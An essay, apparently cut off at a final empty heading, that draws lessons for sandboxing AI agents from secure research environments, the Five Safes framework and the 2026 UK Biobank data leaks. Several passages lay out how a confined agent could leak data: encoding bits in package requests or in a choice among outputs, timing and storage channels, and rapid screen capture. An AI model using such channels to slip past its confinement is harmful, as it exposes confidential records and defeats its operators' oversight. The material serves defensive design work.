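# Lessons from secure data research environments for confining AI agents

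## Secure research environments and the problem of confining an agent

A secure research environment is a controlled computing system where approved researchers analyse confidential data and only checked results may leave. Statistical offices, health services and universities run such systems under several names: trusted research environment, secure data environment, safe haven and, in European Union law, secure processing environment. These systems hold mostly microdata, which has one record per person, household or firm. Researchers need that detail because published tables average most of it away. Data owners worry about it because a postcode, an age and an occupation can together identify one person, even in a record without a name.

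Owners used to deal with this worry by editing the data and sending out a copy. *Trusted Research Environments* (2020), a white paper from Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), describes this "data release" model. The custodian did most of the protective work beforehand by stripping down the dataset, which took time and often made it less useful, and the research team then analysed it on its own machines. In 2020 an alliance of British health and research organisations endorsed the opposite arrangement, in which the data stay in place and analysts log in to use them. HDR UK argues for the newer model on the grounds of richer data, consistent procedures and more openness to the public, but does not call release less secure.

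An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running code and using tools. A hospital that has an agent work on its records, or a company that has one work on its unreleased software, faces much the same problem as a statistical office. The work requires the sensitive material, and some product of the work has to come out. Operators of secure research environments have dealt with that problem for more than twenty years, though with human analysts.

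### One study, from application to release

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, runs an environment called the Secure Research Service, where it counted 868 active projects in July 2026. Suppose a university economist wants to use the Longitudinal Education Outcomes dataset to find out whether children who often changed school earn less as adults. More than 70 of the service's projects already use this dataset, according to *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*, a page by ADR UK, a programme that promotes research on government records.

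The economist first applies for approval of the project, setting out its aims, methods and data. According to ONS, staff check that the application is complete and the study feasible, the Centre for Applied Data Ethics assesses the ethics, the data owners may have to agree, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits the project. Riskier proposals go to a further panel or committee. In the year to September 2026, the median application took 50 working days, or 33 excluding the time it was back with the researcher.

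The economist also needs personal accreditation. ONS asks for a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience. Every applicant takes a course on data security and disclosure, passes a test and signs a declaration to protect confidentiality. Full accreditation lasts five years, and the researcher's name normally goes on a public register. A less qualified colleague can get three years of provisional accreditation if a fully accredited researcher at the same organisation accepts responsibility for any breaches the colleague commits.

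Once both approvals are in place, staff create a project space and connect the requested datasets to it. The economist can then log in from a supervised safe room or a bookable booth called a SafePod. Researchers may also use their own office, or in some cases their home, if their organisation meets ONS's security standards for such connections. The most restrictive dataset in a project determines which of these places researchers may use for the whole project.

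Inside the environment, the economist sees records without names and can run any analysis the project allows. Bringing in outside data requires a separate request. Machine learning is allowed as long as it produces static results such as tables, charts, reports or code, but ONS does not let anyone bring a trained model file in or take one out.

When the analysis produces something worth publishing, the economist submits an output request. An output is anything a user asks to take out of the environment, such as a table, chart, program, log or trained model. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* describes officers who check every requested output. Their checks include whether it fits the project's aims and whether it contains anything that could identify a person, such as a table cell that counts only one or two people. In many environments the file waits in an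 airlock, a technical gate that holds each output until it passes or fails the check. If it passes, the economist may take it out and publish it. The project closes within five years, but the service can reopen it with its files intact if a journal's referees ask for more work.

### The Five Safes

The steps in that story belong to the Five Safes, a framework that now organises most thinking about confidential research data. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to early 2003, when the ONS board received a proposal for a virtual laboratory in which academics could analyse sensitive microdata. The proposal set out four dimensions: safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs. ONS added safe data a few years later so that the framework could also describe files open to everyone. The framework was first called the "VML security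 model", after the laboratory, and its present name turned up in 2013 in a Google search by someone in New Zealand. Statistical offices in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway have since adopted the framework for their research centres.

In *Five Safes*, Desai, Ritchie and Welpton attach one question to each dimension. For safe projects, the data owner asks whether this use of the data is legally and ethically appropriate. The check ranges from a form to a panel of experts, and owners rarely count what society loses when a cautious process turns good research away. For safe people, the owner asks whether the researchers will handle the data properly. According to the paper, most past breaches came from mistakes, and the next largest group came from researchers who ignored a rule because it was inconvenient, not because they wanted to identify anyone.

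Safe settings covers the room and computer system used to access the data, together with supervision and audit. Safe data concerns how easily someone could recognise a person in the records. Desai and colleagues describe a British grading that starts with names and addresses, then moves through social security numbers and combinations of age and postcode to data with a few easily identified people, such as a 109-year-old man living in Brussels. The safest grade has no identifiers or extreme values, even in three-way tables. Safe outputs covers the risk left in the results, and it exists because competent and well-meaning people still make mistakes.

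In the Five Safes framework, "safe" names a scale, much as "temperature" does, so a dataset can score low on safe data without anyone having done anything wrong. Green and Ritchie complain that organisations took the word to mean that every dimension must reach some absolute standard. They mention a government body that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they consider meaningless.

The five dimensions are meant to be considered separately and then judged together. Whether epidemiology is a proper use of a dataset does not depend on how secure the system is, so an ethics committee can settle that question by assuming that someone else will secure the system. Then someone has to review all five together and check that the assumptions hold. The dimensions are often compared to a graphic equaliser, on which an engineer adjusts five sliders until the sound is right. For example,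 a statistical office that publishes a file on the internet gives up all control over who uses it and why, so it must first make the data nearly harmless. An office that admits only trained people to a closed system can leave the data almost unchanged.

A serious objection is that a single weak point in any of the five controls can make the whole arrangement unsafe. I think the dispute conflates two situations. An office may set one control low on purpose and raise the others to compensate, and the equaliser describes that case fairly. But a control may also fail when the others were set on the assumption that it would hold. A secure laboratory keeps detailed records because its security is good, so if that security fails, detailed records get out. Being able to offset one control with others therefore gives little reassurance about what happens when a control fails.

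### Two flows of information

*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) sharpens the framework by separating two flows of information, one of detailed data from the statistical office to a limited set of people and one of outputs to the general public. Safe data describes the content of the first flow, and safe outputs describes the content of the second. The paper draws on the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the legitimate norms of its setting. For example, a patient's diagnosis may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer.

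The authors rate how much control an office has over each safe in four common arrangements. They call the ratings simplified and heuristic.

| Arrangement | People | Projects | Settings | Data | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public files | Not applicable | Very low | Very low | Low | Very high |
| Download by registered users | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Physical data enclave | High | High | Very high | Low | High |
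| Synthetic data with validation | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |

An enclave is a secure research environment. In the last row, researchers write their code on synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble the real ones. The office then runs the code on the real records and releases checked results. In the public-file row, the same edited file can be classified in two ways. Green and Ritchie credit its protection to safe data, whereas Bailie and Gong credit it to safe outputs because an open file goes straight to the public.

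The paper also shows that the Five Safes do not specify who sends the outputs, a gap that matters for agents. A registered user who has downloaded the data can publish alone, while a researcher in an enclave has to negotiate each release with the office. The enclave's protection depends on the office being able to veto a release.

### What European law requires

The European Union's European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 requires this kind of arrangement. Article 73 allows researchers with a permit to access electronic health data only through a secure processing environment. Only natural persons named in the permit may enter, each under a unique identity, and they may reach only the data that the permit covers. The operator must keep identifiable logs of access and activity, retain the access logs for at least a year, and submit to regular audits. The public body that granted access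 must review every download request so that only non-personal data leave. An applicant who needs only statistics can file a simpler request that gives no access to the records.

The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the detailed technical requirements. Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026) wrote a non-binding expert specification, *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies*, to inform these requirements. They reduce the legal definition of a secure processing environment to two conditions, isolation and monitoring, and acknowledge the limits of both. Researchers who find the official route too cumbersome can copy figures off the screen by hand, so each added restriction may encourage the behaviour it was meant to stop. The specification also favours logging access and data transfers over logging everything a user does, because of privacy and the volume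 of logs. This is hard to reconcile with the Regulation's demand for logs of activities. Most of the privacy objection would not apply to an agent, but the volume would still be a problem.

An agent is not a natural person, so on the plain wording a permit could not name one. A named researcher might be able to run an agent as a tool inside the environment, but this may depend on the coming technical requirements for tools.

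### Lampson's confinement problem

Developers usually run an agent in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what a program or agent can reach and change. A sandbox might give the agent one folder of files and no internet connection. One use of a sandbox is to keep the agent from damaging files outside that folder. A harder task, which computer scientists call confinement, is to keep the agent from passing on what it reads inside the folder.

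The term "confinement problem" comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who gives data to a program, called the service, that somebody else owns. If the service does the job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but if it secretly sends the data to its owner, the customer will generally notice nothing.

Lampson sorted the ways a service can leak data into three kinds. Storage channels are places that the service can write to and an outsider can read, such as a permanent file, or a temporary one that the service's owner reads before it disappears. Legitimate channels are communications that the service is supposed to make, such as a bill, whose amount can encode a message. Covert channels are not intended for communication. For example, a service can alternate between heavy computation and pauses, and another program on the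 same machine can detect the pattern from how fast its own work runs.

In one of the storage examples, a service can leak a stream of data without writing to any file. The system doesn't let two programs open the same file at once, so the service opens a file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero. A cooperating program tries to open the file and gets the bit from whether the attempt fails. Two more files act as clocks, one to announce that a bit is ready and the other to acknowledge it.

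A sender using such a route who can choose among *N* distinguishable signals conveys at most log₂ *N* bits each time. A bill with 1,000 possible amounts can therefore carry about 10 bits, enough to single out one record in a thousand. A choice among 1,000 harmless-looking charts can carry the same amount. Such a choice among permitted outputs is now often called a covert channel too, although Lampson would have grouped it with the bill.

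Lampson first required that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. Barring it from calling any other program would then be enough to confine it, but he thought such total isolation impractical. He instead proposed a rule he named transitivity, which requires any program it calls to be either trusted or confined as well. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. For the bill, which is a legitimate channel, the customer works out the correct amount in advance. For covert channels, the supervising system holds the program's use of the machine to an agreed pattern, slowing it down if necessary. If this takes too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on how much leaks instead.

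Lampson had ordinary programs in mind, so applying these rules to AI agents is an inference. Some apply easily. An agent that keeps notes between tasks breaks the rule on memory, and any outside search service an agent calls must be trusted or confined. Masking is harder to apply because, although a customer can calculate a bill beforehand, nobody can calculate the findings of a useful analysis before it is done. Research environments face the same difficulty, and they handle it by letting the analyst write the output and having someone else inspect it before it leaves.

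An output checker mostly guards against honest mistakes, whereas Lampson wanted confinement to hold against any program, including one written to leak information. How far the research controls apply to agents depends a good deal on whether an agent is more like a researcher who makes honest mistakes or a program written to leak.

The main difference is that research environments protect the people described in the data, while an agent's sandbox must also protect outside systems from the agent. The pairings below are also inferences from the research framework and do not appear in the sources on the Five Safes.

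| Safe | In a research environment | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | An approved study with a stated purpose | The assigned task and the limits of its authority |
| People | Trained, accredited researchers | The model, its test record and the people who deploy it |
| Settings | An isolated project space with logs | The sandbox, its network rules and its logs |
| Data | De-identified records needed for the study | The files, passwords and other material within the agent's reach |
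| Outputs | Results that staff check before release | Files, messages and outside actions that need a check before they take effect |

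## Where secure research environments have leaked

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health records, survey answers and genetic data from about 500,000 British volunteers, and it describes its rules for researchers in terms of the Five Safes. In April 2026 sellers on a Chinese website offered some of those records to the public. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), which a committee of the charity's board finished that June, gives a long account of how the records got out. It is mostly an inside account, since all five committee members also sat on other UK Biobank committees, and the secretary was the charity's general counsel, whom the committee interviewed as one of the executives involved. An unnamed outside risk expert added a separate commentary.

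### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April a researcher who asked to stay anonymous emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a marketplace for private sellers owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Over the next three days staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most sellers offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download elsewhere. Three seemed to offer participant-level data, with one record per volunteer.

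The listing in the tip described tables on all 500,000 participants, including codes for their diagnoses. Staff posed as a possible buyer, received screenshots from the seller and traced the data to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said a postgraduate not registered on it had used a colleague's login to export the data and had put them up for sale. Another listing gave too little detail to trace, so a contractor obtained an extract, which UK Biobank matched to a project at Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher there blamed a temporary employee, also unregistered, who had used a registered researcher's account.

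Nobody has explained the remaining listing. It offered code for extracting protein measurements and showed a screenshot of participant identifiers that UK Biobank had supplied to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The project's lead researcher got details of the dataset from the seller and said it was not the hospital's. UK Biobank examined a copy of the dataset and found that it had supplied the data to a different project, run by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital with several partners. So the seller had used identifiers from one project to advertise data from another. UK Biobank banned Chao-Yang and its collaborator, the China-Japan Union Hospital, but may reconsider when the investigation ends.

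A second anonymous researcher complained on 25 April about MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis. UK Biobank could not link the sample dataset in the complaint to any project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University.

Staff could trace screenshots by comparing the identifiers with UK Biobank's records of what each project had received. The operator of an AI agent could do the same by giving each task its own set of identifiers, then using them to trace a leaked fragment to its task. This is an inference from the UK Biobank case, and the method helps only after someone has found the fragment.

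UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through the three listings, which Alibaba removed after the British and Chinese governments became involved. However, the contractor obtained real records from at least one seller. The committee said it relied on what the hospitals told it and had little chance to check it. A hospital facing a ban has a reason to blame an unregistered junior, so the two stories about borrowed accounts are plausible but unconfirmed.

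### How a protected file became a result

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it sent them de-identified data to analyse on their own computers. A contract required them to keep the data secure and delete it when the project ended. In 2021 UK Biobank opened its Research Analysis Platform to all approved researchers, largely because genome sequences for 500,000 people were too big to send out. Everything except the whole genomes could still be downloaded. In mid-2024 UK Biobank adopted a "Platform-by-default" policy, which required researchers to use the platform for any further data, with limited exemptions.

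To enforce the policy, UK Biobank marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable. Files in new project workspaces were marked from the start, and by the end of August 2024 the company that ran the platform had marked those in thousands of existing workspaces. Researchers still had to take out their results, because journals require them for publication, so the platform let them download files they had made themselves.

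Suppose a workspace contains a table of diagnoses with one row per volunteer. The platform blocks researchers from downloading that file, but they must be able to open it to analyse it. A researcher can then delete a column, rename a few variables and save the table as a new file. The new file carries no mark because UK Biobank did not supply it, so the platform treats it as a research result and allows the download, even though it still contains half a million rows. The committee believes that the people behind all three listings did something like this.

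UK Biobank's policy forbade researchers from exporting participant-level data, and their training covered the rule. But no person or program checked whether outgoing files still contained such data. The export route was a legitimate channel in Lampson's terms, and a whole table could leave through it. UK Biobank had attached its rule to particular files, whereas information-flow control would have carried the restriction over to every file derived from them.

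The people in charge knew about the gap. In 2025 UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had agreed to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had output checks. An outside consultancy had started specifying a checking system that March. UK Biobank thought that checking everything by hand would take too many staff, so it was buying an automated checker. In the meantime the rest of the data, including hospital diagnoses, stayed on the platform without output checks.

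The committee's claim that an incident like this "should no longer be possible" once an output check exists seems too strong. The Second Xiangya project had also downloaded data in earlier years, and a check on the platform wouldn't affect copies held elsewhere. It also wouldn't stop someone with a borrowed login from reading the records on screen. It would block the easiest way to remove them in bulk, which is a substantial benefit, but the committee was itself unsure about the sources of the data and should therefore have been more careful.

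### What the monitoring missed

UK Biobank had hired a company to watch the internet and the dark web for its data. The platform's operator also looked for suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but only after it had happened. Neither alerted UK Biobank to the listings. The risk expert concluded that without the anonymous email, UK Biobank might never have known its data were for sale.

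Earlier alerts had led UK Biobank to require a second proof of identity at login. The committee does not say whether the registered researchers had lent their accounts or lost control of them. This matters because a second proof of identity stops a thief who has only a password, but does much less to stop a researcher who is willing to share the code as well.

UK Biobank also asked each institution to confirm once a year that the people with access were correctly registered. The committee's report describes these declarations as "a real-time mechanism" for oversight, although they are annual. They depend on the institution knowing who is using its accounts. According to the hospitals, the people in charge at Second Xiangya and Tongji learned who was using theirs from UK Biobank's letters.

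UK Biobank obtained archived logs from the platform's operator that might show how often disguised exports had happened before. The logs go back to mid-2024, but they are very large, and UK Biobank's committee warned that they may be incomplete. The number of other disguised exports was therefore unknown in June. An institution could have made one without appearing on any website.

The platform was suspended on 23 April at the government's request, nine days after the tip. The full board had learned of the problem only two days before the suspension. The committee's remedy is a standing group of board members who must be told of such incidents within 24 hours. Even 24 hours is long when an agent can copy files without pausing, so its operator would probably want someone on duty who can block outgoing files before investigating.

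### Copies that had already left

By mid-2024 UK Biobank had sent data to researchers on more than 4,000 projects. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before it banned downloads. About 700 institutions with expired contracts had not confirmed that they had deleted the data, although their contracts still required it. Another 200 or so were exempt from the ban. UK Biobank's committee says a further group of unknown size may have taken participant-level data off the platform despite the ban.

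Some institutions that did not confirm deletion may have deleted their copies and ignored the reminder. But UK Biobank cannot see into the computers of 700 institutions, and even a signed confirmation shows only what somebody at the institution believes. The contract allows audits, and the committee now recommends using them, starting with the riskiest cases. In April 2026 about 1,200 projects still properly held downloaded data, and all of them should end by April 2027.

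Some researchers need copies. Louise Thomas, who studies metabolic imaging at the University of Westminster, defended the exemptions in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*. People who develop new ways of measuring organs have to work with the images themselves, and Thomas said their models can take months to build and run, which is not feasible on the platform. Thomas expects that work to stop without exemptions. Any replacement for downloads has to support such work, or researchers will have good reason to keep asking for copies.

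### Data published along with code

A month before the Xianyu tip, UK Biobank was defending itself over a different leak. Journals often ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and most use public repositories such as GitHub. Some researchers uploaded participants' data along with the code. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026) summarises a Guardian investigation, published on 14 March, which found that this had happened dozens of times. One exposed dataset contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants.

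In *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Rocher and Morley report at least 80 legal takedown notices. Luc Rocher, who studies privacy at Oxford, later told the Science Media Centre that UK Biobank data had leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year". The two figures may measure different things, because other people can copy a repository before its owner takes it down, and neither is a count of separate mistakes.

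UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, replied in an open letter to participants, *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (Collins, 2026). He said that a small proportion of researchers had exposed data unintentionally, that UK Biobank had first found a case in 2022, and that there had been no "hack or data breach". He also described mandatory training, a tool for checking code and a daily search for exposed data. The daily search is sensible, but it finds data only after it has been published. The denial of a breach is narrower than it sounds, because people without permission could read the records whether or not anyone had broken into UK Biobank's computers.

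UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* now makes the checking tool compulsory and requires researchers to register their public code accounts. Within 24 hours of publication, a first scan searches the entire history of every file in a repository for signs such as participant identifiers. It has to cover old versions because deleting a file from the current version leaves it in the history. A group of AI agents then reads the repository and judges whether it exposes real participants, and people check the problem cases. UK Biobank can ban researchers who break the policy.

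The first scan should be good at catching honest mistakes. It looks for seven-digit identifiers, among other things, and UK Biobank tells researchers who publish artificial data to use numbers of a different length. Someone who wanted to hide real records could remove or change the identifiers first. The AI review might still notice the records, but UK Biobank has not said how often the review misses something.

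The UK Biobank committee expected accidental uploads to stop once the data stay on the platform, because researchers will have nothing on their own machines to upload. But according to the repository policy, scripts written for the platform may have run on participants' data and can contain some of the data. For instance, an analysis notebook can store a printed table next to the code that produced it. The output check will therefore have to cover code as well as tables, and data hidden inside files are harder to spot than a table with half a million rows.

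An agent asked to tidy up a project and publish its code could easily make the same mistake, and it might do so in many projects at once if it uses the same routine for all of them.

### What a leaked record reveals

UK Biobank removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and health service numbers before researchers see the data. It withholds rare occupations and the hospital that admitted a participant, and by default it blurs the faces in brain scans. Researchers can request a home location, but normally only as a one-kilometre square or a similar small area. They do receive a long medical history, which can be distinctive even without a name.

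The Guardian tested this with a volunteer. According to Digital Health, a reporter used the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation to find the matching hospital records. Rough arithmetic shows why these details were enough. If the birth dates of 400,000 people are spread evenly over 30 years, about 1,100 people share each month and year of birth. If one in a thousand of them had the same operation at about the right time, roughly one candidate remains. Real data are less even, so some people would be harder to find and others easier.

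Collins answered that this was "not a failure of our approach to data confidentiality", because the volunteer had chosen to share the information. The volunteer's consent means that the test violated nobody's privacy, but the reporter needed only two facts, and a relative, a colleague or an employer may know both. Collins also said that UK Biobank had no evidence, after 14 years, of anyone being identified against their will. The committee later expressed this as a rate of less than one in 500,000. The lack of reports cannot support such a rate, because a person who looks up a neighbour's diagnosis has no reason to tell UK Biobank.

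Rocher and Morley cite research showing that records with common demographic and health details are often unique, even when the dataset is incomplete. They also cite the UK's data protection regulator, which regards data as personal if someone could identify people in it using public sources and ordinary investigative methods. The committee partly accepted the point. It complained of "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in work on the subject and recommended new research that takes current and future AI models into account. So far, the only publicly known match was made with the volunteer's cooperation. No one is known to have been matched unwillingly, but there are good theoretical reasons to expect that more matches are possible.

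### New guidance and a slow reopening

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) appeared on 2 July, a month after the committee's report. It covers how government-funded holders of human genomic data should decide on access, how approved users should reach the data, and what to consider when an applicant is outside the UK. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) highlights three expectations: secure data environments, controls on international access, and protective security based on the Five Safes.

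UK Biobank had described itself in terms of the Five Safes for years, so that part of the guidance would not have changed much on its own. It took "safe outputs" to mean that staff reviewed researchers' publications. This review helps show whether a team did the research it promised, but it happens after the results have left and covers only the paper, while the data may be in a different file. Requiring a secure data environment should do more, as long as the term includes a check on everything that leaves.

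The platform stayed shut much longer than UK Biobank had expected. On 23 April, UK Biobank told researchers to expect access again in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, later announced a phased return from September, in which researchers would at first be unable to download even their results. A manual output check with limited capacity was to follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. The committee's detailed schedule has the automated system finished between April and June 2027, so it may arrive later than announced.

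UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* listed three conditions for restoring access. Outside experts had to vouch for the platform's security, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each institution had to be up to date with its training, reports and deletions. UK Biobank was also adding controls on downloads and on uploads from untrusted sources. In mid-September, researchers were still asking under Collins's notice when they would regain access.

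Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security firm had cleared the platform, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 13 November. UK Biobank was then waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. By the start of December, the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) was inviting researchers to a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening". That wording suggests the approvals had come or were close, but it does not show whether anyone had logged in yet. New projects still had to wait because UK Biobank had closed applications and hoped to take them again in late 2026.

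The closure mainly affected researchers who had done nothing wrong. When UK Biobank shut the platform, it stopped analyses halfway through, and researchers wrote in about missed thesis and conference deadlines. It has since promised to extend every project by six months. An operator considering leaving out a control because it would slow the work should weigh that delay against the risk of a stoppage like this one.

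### How often this happens

These events do not give a reliable leak rate. UK Biobank found three listings and sent its suspension notice to 28,582 researchers, but the two people whom the hospitals blamed were not among the registered researchers. Its lawyers issued at least 80 takedown notices, and it had sent data to more than 4,000 projects. That would be about 2% of projects if each notice concerned a different one, but one project can attract several notices. Both counts also include only what somebody noticed. Most of the exposed copies date from a system of downloads, so they are weak evidence of how often a closed environment leaks.

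Evidence from elsewhere is even thinner. Some sellers on Xianyu mentioned the China Kadoorie Biobank, Finland's FinnGen and the American programme All of Us. UK Biobank warned all three, but most of these listings offered analysis services or public statistics, so the mentions are not evidence of a leak. In the United States, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) refers to a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, to monitor "proactively and comprehensively" whether researchers follow the rules for genomic data. Without such monitoring, the NIH is badly placed to say how often researchers break those rules.

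National statistical offices are closer to the closed model, and their evidence is more useful for understanding why leaks happen than how often. The code-repository cases fit the pattern of honest mistakes that Desai and colleagues described, but the attempted sales do not. A fair comparison between services would need the number of breaches, penalties and outputs at each, and some measure of how hard staff looked for leaks. A service that searches public repositories every day will find more leaks than one that waits for an email, but it may still be safer.

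### Whether UK Biobank was an outlier

One reading of these events is that the whole approach failed. UK Biobank vetted its researchers, approved their projects, removed identifying details and put the data on a controlled platform, and the records still ended up for sale. Another reading is that UK Biobank never ran a complete secure research environment, because it had no output check. The campaign group medConfidential takes roughly the second view in *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026), which accuses UK Biobank of telling its funders that it operated a secure data environment when its practice was different.

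Other British services give the second reading some support. Our Future Health, another large volunteer study, describes an airlock for outputs in *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*. Genomics England's *privacy notice* compares its system to "a reading library not a lending library", in which participants' records stay inside. Staff at the Office for National Statistics check every output, and the European Health Data Space Regulation requires a review of every download. Andrew Morris, who directs Health Data Research UK, told the Science Media Centre that such checks are "a critical safeguard". By these standards, UK Biobank's platform lacked an essential check on what researchers took out.

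UK Biobank was an outlier among services that call themselves secure environments, but fairly ordinary among services that send data out, which include other large collections of genetic data. *Cybersecurity Update for Approved Users of NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data*, from the University of California, San Francisco, explains how researchers should protect data they download from NIH repositories. Since January 2025, new and renewed agreements have required researchers to keep those data, and anything derived from them, on computers that meet a federal security standard. This is stricter than a contract with a promise to delete the data, but researchers still hold copies outside the repositories.

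Several scientists thought the blame belonged elsewhere. Thomas told the Science Media Centre that UK Biobank "cannot police the internet" and that a few dishonest people should not bring more restrictions on everyone else. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's Access Committee, warned that locking data away would delay discoveries that help patients. These are fair points about the downsides of tighter restrictions, but they are weaker as a defence of the platform, because output checks exist partly so that a service does not have to rely on every user being honest. Rocher wanted to go further and have researchers send their code to the data, as they do on the British platform OpenSAFELY.

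On the whole, the second reading explains the disguised exports better. A reviewer who opened a file and found one row for each of 500,000 volunteers would have stopped it. A seller could have tried again with smaller or better hidden extracts, but that would have been slower and riskier. The borrowed accounts are more troubling for the approach in general, because any service that vets people must be sure the person at the keyboard is the one it vetted. An airlock at UK Biobank would have limited the damage from those accounts but would not have stopped anyone from using them.

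The table sorts the UK Biobank cases by route. The implications for AI agents in its last column are inferences and do not come from UK Biobank or its critics.

| Route | What happened at UK Biobank | Control that was missing or weak | Possible lesson for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Two unregistered people used registered colleagues' accounts, according to the hospitals | Proof that the person at the keyboard is the one UK Biobank approved | Give the agent its own identity and permissions, separate from its user's login |
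| Disguised exports | Users changed supplied files and downloaded them as results | A check on the contents of outgoing files | Check what a file contains, whatever its name and whoever made it |
| Careless publication | Researchers uploaded participants' data along with their code | A check on code and its history before publication | Check code, notebooks and logs as strictly as tables |
| Undeleted copies | About 700 institutions had not confirmed deletion | Audits of deletion, or a system that sends out no copies | Have the operator erase the agent's working files and stored notes, and do not rely on the agent's word |

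## Closing the computing environment

UK Biobank's records left through an export route that nobody was checking. Under the Five Safes, a safe setting has as few export routes as possible, so that staff can watch them all. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* (Churches, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that the University of New South Wales has run since 2018. ERICA uses Amazon's public cloud, and three Australian government agencies have also adopted it.

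An ERICA user logs in with a password and a one-time code and gets a Windows or Linux desktop. The desktop runs in a data centre in Sydney, and the user's computer only displays it. The developers blocked email, USB drives, web uploads and the shared clipboard. They also blocked lookups of outside internet addresses, because a program can hide data in those requests. Files can enter or leave only through a web page called the Hub, where someone must approve each transfer.

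### What a remote desktop leaves open

Anyone who can read a screen can photograph it, so Churches and colleagues, who include ERICA's developers, overstate the case when they call unapproved transfers "impossible". For *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff from 22 services, mostly British, and heard that screen capture was a gap. One service monitored researchers' laptops for screenshot programs. Services could stop users from copying text out of the desktop but could not reliably stop them from pasting text in.

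None of the 22 services reported a breach serious enough to notify the authorities. This is weak evidence, since most of the operators the researchers approached did not take part.

Removing data by capturing the screen is slow for a person. At 50 rows a screenshot, half a million records would take 10,000 screenshots, but an agent that took one every three seconds would finish in a little over eight hours. An agent could also leak records without anyone intending it. If a researcher asks an agent on a laptop to operate the remote desktop, the agent typically sends pictures of the screen to its model, which often runs on the developer's servers. Any confidential records on the screen would leave with each picture, even if the service blocked the clipboard. These are inferences, since services designed their desktops for human users.

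A closed desktop also restricts only the people who have to use it. *FAIR by design (TRACE)* (Müller, Geisler and colleagues, 2026) describes one at LMU Munich that opens in a browser and blocks downloads and the clipboard. Researchers without access to the university's internal network must use it, but approved internal staff may still export data from the source database if the data's owner agrees. Across three studies, manual exports from that database fell from 42.4 to 4.7 per 30 days after the system launched. Müller and colleagues warn that they had no comparison group and that exports also vary with a study's stage.

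### Package mirrors

Cutting off the internet stops a program from sending records directly to an outside computer. It also blocks access to packages, the add-on programs for languages such as R and Python that most analyses need. ERICA's developers dealt with this by allowing connections only to a short list of destinations, including package repositories, system updates and security software.

Each exception can carry a little information out. If a program may request any of 1,024 packages, each request can carry 10 bits, about as much as Lampson's bill, and 50 requests can encode about 60 characters for whoever sees the repository's records. That is enough for a password or a patient's diagnosis, though it is a poor way to remove a dataset.

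An operator can close this channel by keeping its own copy of the packages on an internal mirror. Requests then stay inside the environment, and staff can screen packages before anyone installs them. But every workspace may use the same mirror, so by Lampson's transitivity rule the mirror must itself be trusted or confined. The mirror breaks this rule if one user can leave something in it that another can see.

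### Separate workspaces

Operators keep projects apart for two main reasons. Someone who could combine two projects' data might identify people whom neither dataset identifies alone, and a stolen login should expose only one project. One ERICA installation can hold up to 255 project spaces. Each has its own network, and the developers set up the connections so that traffic cannot pass between projects through shared services. They also create every space from the same scripts. This prevents one-off mistakes by administrators, although an error in the scripts could reach every space.

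Most of the services Kavianpour and colleagues studied used separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own memory and storage. A few put several users on one machine so that a heavy analysis could use its full power. This weakens isolation, so malicious code in one project might reach another project's data. Even separate virtual machines compete for any hardware they share, which leaves some room for the timing signals Lampson described.

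TRACE, the Munich system, discards each virtual machine after use, but that machine holds little more than a web browser. The analysis tools run on the university's servers, and the user's files stay in a home directory, so discarding the machine does not satisfy Lampson's ban on memory between calls. To wipe an agent's memory, an operator would have to clear every place where the agent can write, as well as restart the machine it runs on.

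### What may come in

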